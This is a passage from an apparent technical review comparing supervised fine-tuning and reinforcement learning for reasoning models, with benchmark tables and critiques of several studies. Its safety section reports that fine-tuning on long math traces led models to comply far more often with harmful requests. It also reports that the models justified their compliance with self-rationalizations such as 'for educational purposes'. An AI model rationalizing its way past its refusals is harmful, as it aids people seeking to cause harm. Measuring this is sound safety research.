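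These models differ in much more than the training method. All six RL models started from base models, but seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so they had more of that ability to lose. SimpleRL-7B went from 47.4 to 48.4 on IFEval, while OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, went from 80.0 to 47.7. They ended up almost equally good at following instructions, but on the index the first change is a small gain and the second is a 40 percent loss. RL might not have avoided that loss, since DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only RL model in the survey that started from a similar level, fell from 83.8 to 59.8.

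The models also improved by different amounts in mathematics. On AIME 2024, OpenThinker2-7B rose from 12.0 to 56.3 and SimpleRL-7B from 3.3 to 15.7. Dividing the change in other subjects' scores by the gain in mathematics corrects for this only if losses in those subjects grow in proportion to that gain, which nobody has established for these models. Their developers also used different questions and teachers, and the base models' full pretraining data is not public. A model that had already seen many worked solutions might need only a little RL, whereas another might need to learn much more.

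One pair in the survey avoids several of these problems. Huan and colleagues trained an SFT model from Qwen3-14B-Base on the 232,000 questions behind General-Reasoner, an existing RL model with the same base. The questions cover subjects such as chemistry and business as well as mathematics. The RL model scored 72.0 on IFEval and 55.7 on HaluEval, while the SFT model scored 31.7 and 10.8. Both scored below the base model on CoQA and MC-TACO. They report a non-reasoning index of +38.9 for the RL model, but the scores they list work out to about −6.5. RL clearly did less damage than SFT here, but the evidence that it improved non-reasoning tasks overall is weak.

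### How far the models moved

To look for a cause, Huan and colleagues measured how much each method had changed the model, first by comparing its token probabilities before and after training. For the RL model, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval. For the SFT model trained on solutions without thinking, it was 0.372 and 0.283.

They also generated responses with each trained model and checked how the base model ranked every token. A token ranked first by the trained model and fourth by the base model, for example, had shifted by three places. The average shift was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

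Their examples of individual tokens are harder to interpret. For the resignation email, they count 14 shifted tokens after RL and 158 after SFT, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematics trace. But the SFT response was more than 3,000 tokens long and the RL response only a few hundred. If the counts cover the full responses, the share of shifted tokens was similar in both.

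Huan and colleagues then compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at every layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, kept two directions, and measured how far the average position had moved. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for RL, 19.2 for SFT with thinking traces and 21.4 for SFT without them.

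On non-reasoning tasks, where the explanation matters most, the size of the shift doesn't predict which model lost more. The RL model and the SFT model with thinking traces moved almost the same distance (36.9 and 38.2), but their average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The other SFT model moved about three times as far (113.7) and scored 29.0. The measure uses only two directions, which capture a small part of a hidden state, and a large movement along them may not affect the answer at all.

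The token measurements are more useful because they show that RL produced a large gain in mathematics while staying close to the base model's usual output, so such a gain doesn't require a large shift. They don't show that staying close preserved the other abilities, because Huan and colleagues didn't vary the size of the shift alone. The much higher learning rate in SFT could have caused both the larger shift and the losses.

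### Comparisons by other researchers

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested separate skills, such as calculation and listing every possible case. They found a more even profile across skills after RL and sharper gains and losses after SFT. They used the models from Huan's experiment, so this is a closer look at the same training runs, not a replication.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to replicating the experiment. They used nearly the same mathematics questions and the same kind of teacher traces, but trained the models themselves. Besides Qwen3-14B-Base, they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions. Each cell gives the score before training, after SFT and after RL.

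| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 / 63.0 / 33.1 | 25.9 / 31.4 / 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 / 66.7 / 63.5 | 76.5 / 67.4 / 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (appropriate refusals) | 74.0 / 24.5 / 66.3 | 77.1 / 48.9 / 75.9 |

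RL beat SFT on 12 of the 14 tests outside mathematics with Qwen and on all 14 with Gemma. But RL also lowered 6 of Qwen's scores and 10 of Gemma's compared with the models before training. The replication therefore supports the claim that RL does less harm than SFT, but it does not reproduce the uniform improvement in Huan's table.

In the survey, DAPO-Qwen-32B became much worse at following instructions after RL, while Gemma kept nearly all of that ability. But RL taught Gemma very little mathematics, so Gemma may have kept its other skills partly because RL changed it little. Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's wider losses after SFT to the traces, which came from a Qwen model and so suited Qwen better.

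In Cheng's experiment, SFT also improved Qwen's competition mathematics much more than RL did, whereas Huan and colleagues found the two methods about equally effective. Huan's RL run scored 55.7 on AIME 2024 after 140 steps, while Cheng's scored 33.1 after 200. Such different results from similar recipes are a reason not to rely on a single run of either method.

The replication's SFT scores have the same measurement problem as before. Cheng and colleagues tested these models with thinking on and limited responses to 4,096 tokens on several benchmarks, including WildGuardTest. On a science benchmark with this limit, both SFT models scored zero, probably because they often ran out of tokens before answering. Both also scored zero on HaluEval, where the limit was 32,768 tokens, so short limits don't explain every failure.

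Comparisons in other subjects have found similar gaps. Mistral AI's report *Magistral* (2025) compares RL with distillation on the same 24-billion-parameter model. RL did better on mathematics and GPQA, but slightly worse on programming. In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), SFT raised an image-reading model's score on visual mathematics from 71.3 to 75.9 but lowered its score on a broad set of college-level questions from 68.1 to 65.4. RL raised the college-level score to 74.5. The report concludes that SFT mostly teaches a style of reasoning, but a loss of 2.7 points on one benchmark is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

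Results in medicine show why a model can reason worse without answering fewer questions correctly. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the quality of a model's reasoning separately from the accuracy of its facts. On medical questions, the reasoning score was 0.39 before training, 0.22 after SFT and 0.42 after RL. But SFT also added medical knowledge, which improved accuracy on hard medical questions more than better reasoning did.

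Not every comparison favors RL. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), both SFT on general reasoning traces and RL on mathematics questions improved performance on medical and image-based tests, but the training data differed, so the two methods can't be ranked cleanly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on Qwen3-14B, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on five reasoning benchmarks, results on general abilities were mixed, and the paper reports that longer SFT can change the outcome. This partly agrees with Cheng's Qwen experiment, in which SFT also beat RL on graduate-level science but did far worse at following instructions. Which method scores higher overall depends heavily on how many of the tests require long reasoning and how many require a short answer in a set form.

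## Do longer training, better traces and larger models close the gap?

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT model for about one and a half passes over its training questions before testing it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained theirs for eight passes. Its scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they started. The recovery depended on good traces and a capable base model. After training, the model also complied with harmful requests far more often.

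### A dip and a recovery

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the same base model Huan's team used, on 20,480 mathematics problems. Each problem came with one long trace from Qwen3-32B that reached the correct answer. An epoch, or one full pass through the data, took 80 updates.

The first experiment, which stopped training after a single epoch, mostly reproduced the earlier result. Scores rose from 14.7 to 44.3 percent on AIME 2024 but by less than 3 points on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, and fell from 64.2 to 54.3 on IFEval, the instruction-following test. With a learning rate one fifth as high, programming scores also fell below the base model's.

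HaluEval did not follow the earlier pattern. Huan's SFT model scored 2.3 percent on it, while the score of Ren and colleagues' model rose from 54.7 to 76.0 percent after one epoch, so longer training can't explain the difference. Scoring may explain some of the differences between the two studies. On IFEval, for example, Ren and colleagues delete the model's thinking before checking its response, so an opening like "Okay, so I need to" doesn't count against it.

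They then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. Scores are percentages.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per MATH500 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 22,900 |
| 40 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 7,400 |
| 80 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 6,300 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 5,500 |
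| 320 | 60.3 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 67.6 | 5,200 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 5,300 |

(The paper gives the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 41.8 in most places and 44.1 in one. The gain is about 20 points either way.)

After 20 updates, when scores were lowest, the model's responses on IFEval averaged 28,200 tokens (last column). That is close to the limit of 32,768, so many of them probably never reached an answer. This suggests that the model had learned to keep writing but not to stop. Later the responses became shorter and the scores rose.

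Ren and colleagues also compare two attempts at one geometry problem. After 40 updates, the model derives an equation it can't solve, repeatedly detects that it is stuck, and runs out of tokens. After 640 updates, it makes an arithmetic mistake, solves the problem a second way, finds that the results disagree, and goes back to correct the faulty step.

The pattern repeated across three runs with different random seeds. The average LiveCodeBench score fell to 15.5 percent, then rose to 54.5 percent by the end, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points at both stages. The pattern also appeared when DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces, and when the traces covered programming problems instead of math problems.

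Instruction following recovered less reliably than reasoning did. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8 to 43.8 percent on LiveCodeBench but fell from 55.2 to 42.3 on IFEval. InternLM2.5-20B-Base also improved in programming and science, while its IFEval score fell from 51.1 to 46.9. After eight epochs of SFT, both models still showed some of the damage that Huan and colleagues had found.

### Repeating examples or adding new ones

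Training for eight epochs instead of one gives a model more updates and also repeats the same traces. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 updates with 32 examples per update. One run went through all 20,480 traces once, and the other went through about 2,500 of them eight times. The repeated-trace run scored higher on nearly every test, with 61.7 percent against 48.0 on AIME 2024 and 59.9 against 46.8 on GPQA-Diamond.

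The main run, which trained on all the traces eight times, did better still. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that variety helps. It probably does, but the main run also used 256 examples per update and so processed eight times as much text.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took repetition much further. They trained three base models for 51,200 updates each, with one example per update, and varied only the number of different examples. The traces came from a general collection that included mathematics, programming and conversation. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

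| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo did more than twice as well when trained repeatedly on 400 traces as when trained once on 51,200. The setup favored training for one epoch, because Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for each model over one epoch.

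The study also measured memorization, as the share of tokens in the training traces that the model's top prediction got right. For Olmo this was 76 percent after one epoch, 98 after sixteen and 100 after thirty-two. Accuracy on new problems rose with memorization and leveled off once the model had memorized the traces, so "SFT memorizes" does not explain poor generalization here. But Qwen3-4B lost more than half its best accuracy when training continued after it had memorized the data.

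Kopiczko and colleagues do not determine what causes the gain, but much of it seems to come from models finishing their responses. After one epoch, the models finished only 24 percent of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89 percent after thirty-two. Olmo scored 11.5 percent on GPQA after one epoch, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have given no answer. A developer who saw only the scores might mistake these unfinished responses for an inability to reason about science.

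Long training can also hurt a model if the learning rate stays too high. Ren and colleagues extended their main run to sixteen epochs with three learning-rate schedules. When the rate decreased over time, as in the main run, most scores held steady or improved. When it stayed constant, IFEval ended at 60.9, below the base model. When it was constant and twice as high, LiveCodeBench ended at 30.9 and IFEval at 49.5, both well below the base model, and AIME 2024 fell from a peak of 56.7 to 37.0. MATH500 was still at 90.7, so a developer monitoring only that test would have missed most of the harm.

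### What the traces contain

Ren and colleagues then kept the training schedule and changed the examples. They prepared four sets of about 20,000:

- **Long traces** are the mathematics traces from the main run.
- **Solutions only** are the same traces without the thinking, which leaves the tidy solution at the end.
- **Human solutions** answer the same questions, but people wrote them. They are usually short and sometimes skip steps.
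- **Countdown traces** are long traces, also by Qwen3-32B, for a number game. The player combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target.

These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training examples | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
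| Solutions only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Removing the thinking from the training traces eliminated nearly all of the gain on AIME 2024, although the questions and final solutions stayed the same. It also cut most of the training text, so the drop could come from losing the exploration or simply from training on less text. The short solutions worked slightly better on IFEval, which makes sense because IFEval measures how exactly a model follows instructions.

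Training on the human solutions made the model worse at almost everything, and training longer barely helped. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions. Qwen models might instead imitate another Qwen model's prose more easily than a person's. That is less likely given the results for InternLM, which comes from a different family and still did much worse with the human solutions than with Qwen's. But student models might learn more easily from text written by any language model, and these results don't rule that out. Anyone who had tested SFT with only the human solutions as training data would have concluded that it doesn't generalize.

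The most surprising result came from Countdown, a game that involves no algebra, geometry or science. Training on it raised MATH500 scores by almost 14 points and GPQA-Diamond scores by about 9. It also led to better results on mathematics than training on the solutions-only set, even though that set consisted of mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general procedures from the traces, such as breaking a problem down, checking a result and backtracking from a dead end.

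That reading is plausible, but the scores don't show whether the model learned these procedures from Countdown or already had them and began using them more. Its MATH500 responses were about twice as long after training, so it may just have worked longer on problems it was already capable of solving.

The effect also depends on the student. Ren and colleagues give Countdown results for six base models. The four that started above 65 percent on MATH500 gained 11 to 18 points. The other two started below 60, and of these, InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point and Qwen3-1.7B lost almost two. Ren and colleagues suggest that a search procedure is of little use to a model that lacks the mathematical knowledge to apply it. This fits the scores and would explain why InternLM gained 27 points from mathematics traces but almost nothing from Countdown. But all four models with large gains are Qwen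 models, so something in Qwen's pretraining could be responsible instead.

Correct final answers in the training traces seem to matter less than one might expect. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on two sets of traces from the same teacher, one with only correct final answers and one with only wrong ones. After sixteen epochs, the wrong-answer model scored 29.3 percent on GPQA and the right-answer model scored 23.4 percent. The wrong-answer model also scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0 percent against 37.3) but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3 percent against 34.2). They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which were more useful as examples. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain mostly sound steps, so these results don't show that the student can learn as well without good reasoning in its traces.

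### Small models learn the length first

Ren and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training four Qwen3 base models on the same long mathematics traces for eight epochs. The table gives their scores before and after training.

| Parameters | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per MATH500 response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 16,800 |
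| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 7,600 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 6,600 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 5,300 |

The smallest model never recovered from the dip in performance. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. It had learned to announce checks but not carry them out. The 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and stopped.

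The smallest model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0 to 33.7, and its HaluEval score rose from 41.8 to 59.4, so Ren and colleagues go too far in saying that its gains were marginal or negative on every benchmark. In some respects, the model did better when trained on short solutions than on long traces. After training on solutions only, it scored 40.6 on IFEval and 27.1 on GPQA-Diamond, although guessing would give about the same score on GPQA-Diamond.

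Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the largest and smallest models gave to each token in eleven long training traces, to see what the small model had failed to learn. The larger model often gave much higher probabilities to words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction. They infer that the small model can learn local calculations but not when to reconsider. However, they ranked the words by how often a large difference occurred, and these words are common in any long trace. The ranking would look similar if the larger model were better at predicting all tokens.

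*Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar dip by changing the amount of data. The researchers fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces and tested them only on mathematics. With 8,000 traces, even Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50 to 45 percent, and Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting point with 16,000 traces, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma-3-1B never recovered. After all 220,000 traces, the Qwen model scored 11 percent, down from 14, and Gemma scored 15 percent, down from 24.

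After training on only 8,000 traces, a Qwen model reconsidered its work in about 75 percent of its responses, up from under 5 percent. Luo and colleagues argue that this habit makes responses longer, and that each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. They tested this on arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge or strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 3,600 tokens per problem instead of 600, and its accuracy dropped by 30 percent. The responses were far shorter than the 16,384-token limit, so cut-off answers probably don't explain the drop. But training changed both the length of the responses and the quality of the steps, so the experiment doesn't show that length caused the errors.

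These results appear to conflict with those of Kopiczko and colleagues, who got better scores from fewer examples, because the two teams held different things constant. Kopiczko's models processed the same number of examples in every run, counting repeats, so a smaller set meant more repetition. Luo's models saw each trace only two to four times, and the larger sets came with more examples per update, so the models trained on them processed far more text. Luo and colleagues stopped at four passes over the 8,000 traces, and Kopiczko's results suggest that more passes might have brought some of Luo's models out of the dip without new data.

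RL didn't repair the damage from too little SFT. After Luo and colleagues applied GRPO to small Qwen models, those first fine-tuned on 8,000 traces still performed worse than those with no SFT. Models fine-tuned on 128,000 traces ended up performing better than those with no SFT, including the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which had been worse than its original version before RL.

Size alone doesn't explain how much a model gains from the traces. InternLM has more parameters than any Qwen model in these comparisons, but it gained less in programming than Qwen3-14B did. The largest model that Ren and colleagues trained has 27 billion parameters, so how far the trend continues beyond that size is unknown.

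### Against RL on the same questions

An improvement over the base model doesn't show how SFT compares with RL, so Ren and colleagues ran their matched comparison with GRPO. They kept the questions, the number of updates, the questions per update and the maximum response length the same. They tried two versions of the reward, one that gave credit for correct formatting only when the answer was right and one that gave it whether or not the answer was right.

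SFT led by a wide margin on reasoning, scoring 66.0 percent on AIME 2024 against 19.7 for the better GRPO run, 63.3 against 51.2 on GPQA-Diamond, and 55.1 against 44.0 on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, SFT scored 68.9, between the two GRPO runs at 65.9 and 69.7. SFT and both GRPO runs finished above the base model on all nine tests, including those that don't require long reasoning.

Ren and colleagues rightly don't conclude that SFT is better in general. They didn't match the total computation or the number of tokens the models generated. GRPO is also sensitive to the design of the reward, and it can suffer from entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts become so alike that GRPO has little to compare. Their GRPO runs look weak because Huan's RL run reached 55.7 percent on AIME 2024 from the same base model, so a better run might have closed most of the gap. SFT also had the advantage of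 examples from a model more than twice the student's size.

The comparison shows that training on mathematics traces does not have to cause losses as large as those in Huan's SFT model, but it gives little reason to prefer either method for a new subject.

### The cost in safety

Training on the long traces also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the responses. They counted an attack as successful if the response fully complied. For Qwen3-14B, they also searched the responses for self-rationalization, where the model justifies answering, for instance on the grounds that the request is "for educational purposes".

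| Qwen3-14B | Successful attacks | Responses with self-rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After SFT on solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| After SFT on long traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Both training sets contained the same mathematics questions and solutions, and neither was about harmful subjects, so the thinking text is the most likely source of the difference. General helpfulness can't easily explain it, because the model trained only on solutions scored higher on AlpacaEval, which tests how helpful open-ended responses are, but still refused most harmful requests. Qwen3-8B and InternLM showed the same pattern.

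The evidence for self-rationalization as the cause is weaker. Across checkpoints of the long-trace run, self-rationalization and successful attacks had a correlation of 0.979. But the detector counts phrases, and longer responses have more room for them. In the solutions-only run, self-rationalization became five times as common while successful attacks barely increased, so such phrases don't lead to compliance by themselves.

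Ren and colleagues hypothesize, but haven't directly tested, that long traces may strengthen a "persistent problem-solving prior", a tendency to keep looking for ways around obstacles to an answer. The model would then treat its own inclination to refuse a harmful request like a failed approach to a mathematics problem, and a long stretch of thinking would give it more opportunity to overcome that inclination. If this is right, the loss of safety is itself a case of transfer from mathematics to another domain.

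They didn't run the safety test on their GRPO models, so their results can't show whether RL would have avoided the increase in compliance with harmful requests. In Cheng's experiment, RL on mathematics reduced appropriate refusals much less than SFT did, though unfinished responses probably account for some of that difference. Unfinished responses can't explain the increase here, since a model that never reaches an answer would comply with fewer harmful requests.

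## What happens when both methods get the same amount of data?

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually give both methods the same questions, but not the same amount of training text. If RL samples eight attempts at each question, it trains on all eight, right and wrong, while SFT usually gets one correct solution. Hou and colleagues removed this imbalance in steps. SFT caught up with RL outside mathematics once it had as many traces as RL had attempts, but only when most or all of the traces came from a model already trained with RL, at least for the main model they tested.

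### One trace per question

Hou and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 questions from DAPO, a public mathematics dataset. For SFT, they prepared two sets of traces on the same questions, with one correct trace for each question where they could get one. Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, wrote the first set, and the GRPO-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote the second. They also trained on mixtures of the two sets.

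The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and twelve other tests, followed by a breakdown of the twelve. MMLU-Pro+ is a variant of MMLU-Pro. The mathematics averages for SFT and the last column are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| Training | Mathematics | All twelve others | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Remaining ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
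| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, traces from the RL-trained copy | 51.3 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained copy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, traces from Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

All three SFT models did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tests. The RL-trained copy was a better source of traces than the stronger Qwen3-14B, which fits the theory that a model learns best from text similar to its own.

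The 70:30 mixture did best, but the scores didn't change smoothly with the ratio. With 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent Qwen3-14B traces, the averages on the twelve tests were 38.7, 40.1, 35.4, 36.3 and 36.7. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, the model trained on 90 percent Qwen3-14B traces scored 53.8, while the one trained on 100 percent scored 36.5. Replacing a tenth of the data is unlikely to change a model's knowledge that much, so these results are weak evidence for any exact ratio.

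### Scores below guessing

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that guessed would get about 10 percent. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's traces got 1.1 percent, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The two MMLU-Pro tests account for 3.4 of the 3.7 points between the average scores of RL and the 70:30 mixture. On the other ten tests, the two models score almost the same.

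The base model's scores also look too low. It got 9.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the model's developers, lists 45.0 and 70.4. The developers may have used different prompts, and if so, the gap confirms how much the scores depend on presentation. RL on mathematics raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7, almost the same as the developers' score before any RL.

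Some of the transfer from mathematics may only be the model going back to answering in the expected format. Four of the twelve tests (MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and the planning benchmark ACPBench) account for 88 percent of RL's total gain. RL gained an average of 1.7 points on the other eight.

Hou and colleagues don't discuss answer formats on MMLU-Pro or report how many responses the scoring program failed to read. Scoring scripts for this test may search only for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. The mathematics prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and such a script could miss a correct letter that appeared only there. But the RL run used the same instruction and its model scored well, so boxed answers can't be the whole explanation. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) treats this as a general problem with testing reasoning models,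 since the extraction method can change which answer is scored.

### Matching attempt for attempt

Hou and colleagues then changed the size of the SFT sets to match different parts of the RL run. They first kept only the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during RL, with one correct trace for each. Scores outside mathematics improved even though the set was smaller. Hou and colleagues suggest that traces for questions too hard for the model do harm.

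Next, they gave SFT as many correct traces for each question as RL had produced. With these 39,623 traces, SFT was only slightly behind RL. Finally, they added 98,641 traces with wrong final answers to match all of RL's attempts, for a total of 138,264. They repeated this last step with Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the averages on the twelve tests outside mathematics.

| Training, with all attempts matched | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
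|---|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| SFT, traces from the RL-trained copy | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| SFT, best mixture | 44.4 (90:10) | 42.6 (50:50) |
| SFT, traces from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 39.7 |

SFT therefore caught up at the last step. The evidence that it can also overtake RL is much weaker. The best mixture led RL by 0.6 points with one model and 0.1 with the other. For the larger lead, the standard errors are 0.42 for the mixture and 0.43 for RL, and they cover only the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They also chose the best mixture by its score on these same tests. The best ratio changed from 70:30 to 90:10 when the dataset grew, and it was 50:50 for the other model.

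The RL run was also short. It used 138,264 attempts on 17,391 questions, almost exactly eight per question, so the model went through the questions about once. Huan's run used about eight times as many attempts, and the run behind *DeepSeek-R1* used nearly forty times as many. It is an open question whether SFT would keep up with RL over runs that long.

RL makes below-average attempts less likely, but SFT raises the probability of every token in the wrong traces, including the wrong answer at the end. Surprisingly, training on them didn't hurt. To find out why, Hou and colleagues took 10,000 wrong traces from each source and had two larger models grade the steps before the final answer. One grader rated the steps entirely or mostly correct in 91 percent of cases, and the other in 82 percent. The researchers checked 200 of each grader's labels by hand and disagreed with 3 from the first and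 15 from the second.

They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong traces with new correct ones, and the average changed little, from 43.7 to 43.4. Because they replaced only a tenth of the wrong traces, the test could have missed a modest harm from the wrong traces. Still, Kopiczko and colleagues also got good results from traces with wrong answers.

### Copying the RL-trained model

The model that wrote the best traces was itself the product of the RL run, so SFT did not replace RL here. If $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL-trained model and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the average SFT loss on a question, with traces sampled freely from $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, is

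$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{RL}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi_{\text{RL}})+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

$H(\pi_{\text{RL}})$ is the entropy of the RL-trained model's responses, a measure of how varied they are, and training the student can't change it. The loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, meaning the student has become a copy of the RL-trained model. With enough samples and the same base model, SFT should therefore come close to RL's scores on every subject. A result of 43.7 against 43.8 is consistent with successful copying.

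This would also explain why the wrong traces were harmless. The RL-trained model makes mistakes, so a set with some wrong traces resembles its output more closely than a set with only correct ones. The match isn't exact, because Hou and colleagues set the number of right and wrong traces based on what happened during RL, not on how often the finished model succeeds.

They argue that their method shouldn't be called distillation because they control the makeup of the dataset and test on subjects that the traces don't cover. But the student still learned from a model that had already acquired the skill through RL. Lin and colleagues' experiments with the card game and Sokoban have the same limitation.

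The experiment with traces from Qwen3-14B comes closer to testing whether more data is enough without RL on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 after fine-tuning on all 138,264 traces, only 1.8 points more than with one trace per question and 7.1 points less than with RL. Taken at face value, this means that the source of the traces matters more than their number.

Unreadable answers could account for much of that gap as well. Hou and colleagues give only the average for this run, but if its two MMLU-Pro scores stayed near 1 percent, they would explain 6.3 of the 7.1 points. In that case, a few more examples in the right answer format might have been more useful than 120,000 further mathematics traces.

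### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues argue instead that more traces help because a larger set contains more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each trace and merged the labels into a list of 138, including Vieta's formulas, parity arguments and generating functions. They count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times. The set with one trace per question from the RL-trained copy covers 101 methods, the set with eight covers 132, and the attempts during RL covered 137.

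This count would rise even if the additional traces contained nothing new. A method that appears 20 times in the small set should appear about 160 times in a set eight times as large, and so pass the threshold. Many of the labels are topics, such as probability, prime numbers and eigenvalues, which depend more on the questions than on how the model approaches them.

Hou and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained one model on traces that used only the common methods (the top 80 percent) and another on ordinary traces from the RL-trained copy, then counted how often each model used rare methods.

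| Training traces | MMLU-Pro, all uses | MMLU-Pro, in correct responses | MMLU-Pro+, all uses | MMLU-Pro+, in correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods only | 455 | 40 | 431 | 21 |
| Ordinary mix | 550 | 108 | 589 | 84 |

The model that had seen rare methods used them more, so the content of the traces does affect how a model works in other subjects. It is less clear whether this raises the scores. Uses on MMLU-Pro rose by about a fifth, but uses in correct responses nearly tripled, so something else must have improved too. On these two tests, it could easily have been the share of answers that the program could read. MMLU-Pro also has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct uses would add little more than half a percentage point if the counts cover the whole test.

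More traces also mean more training, so Hou and colleagues checked whether extra training on the same traces would work equally well. They trained on the 39,623 correct traces for three epochs. They also trained on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the full set for two, four and eight epochs, which kept the amount of training constant. Scores outside mathematics fell when they used the smaller sets, and they conclude that the number of different traces matters more than the amount of compute.

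Kopiczko and colleagues found nearly the opposite: repeating a small set of traces beat training once on a much larger one. But the smallest set in the newer study had about 17,000 traces, several times as many as most of the sets they had repeated. Much of the gain from repetition also seems to have come from models learning to finish their responses, and a student copying its own RL-trained version may not have had trouble with that.

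### A theorem about a very small model

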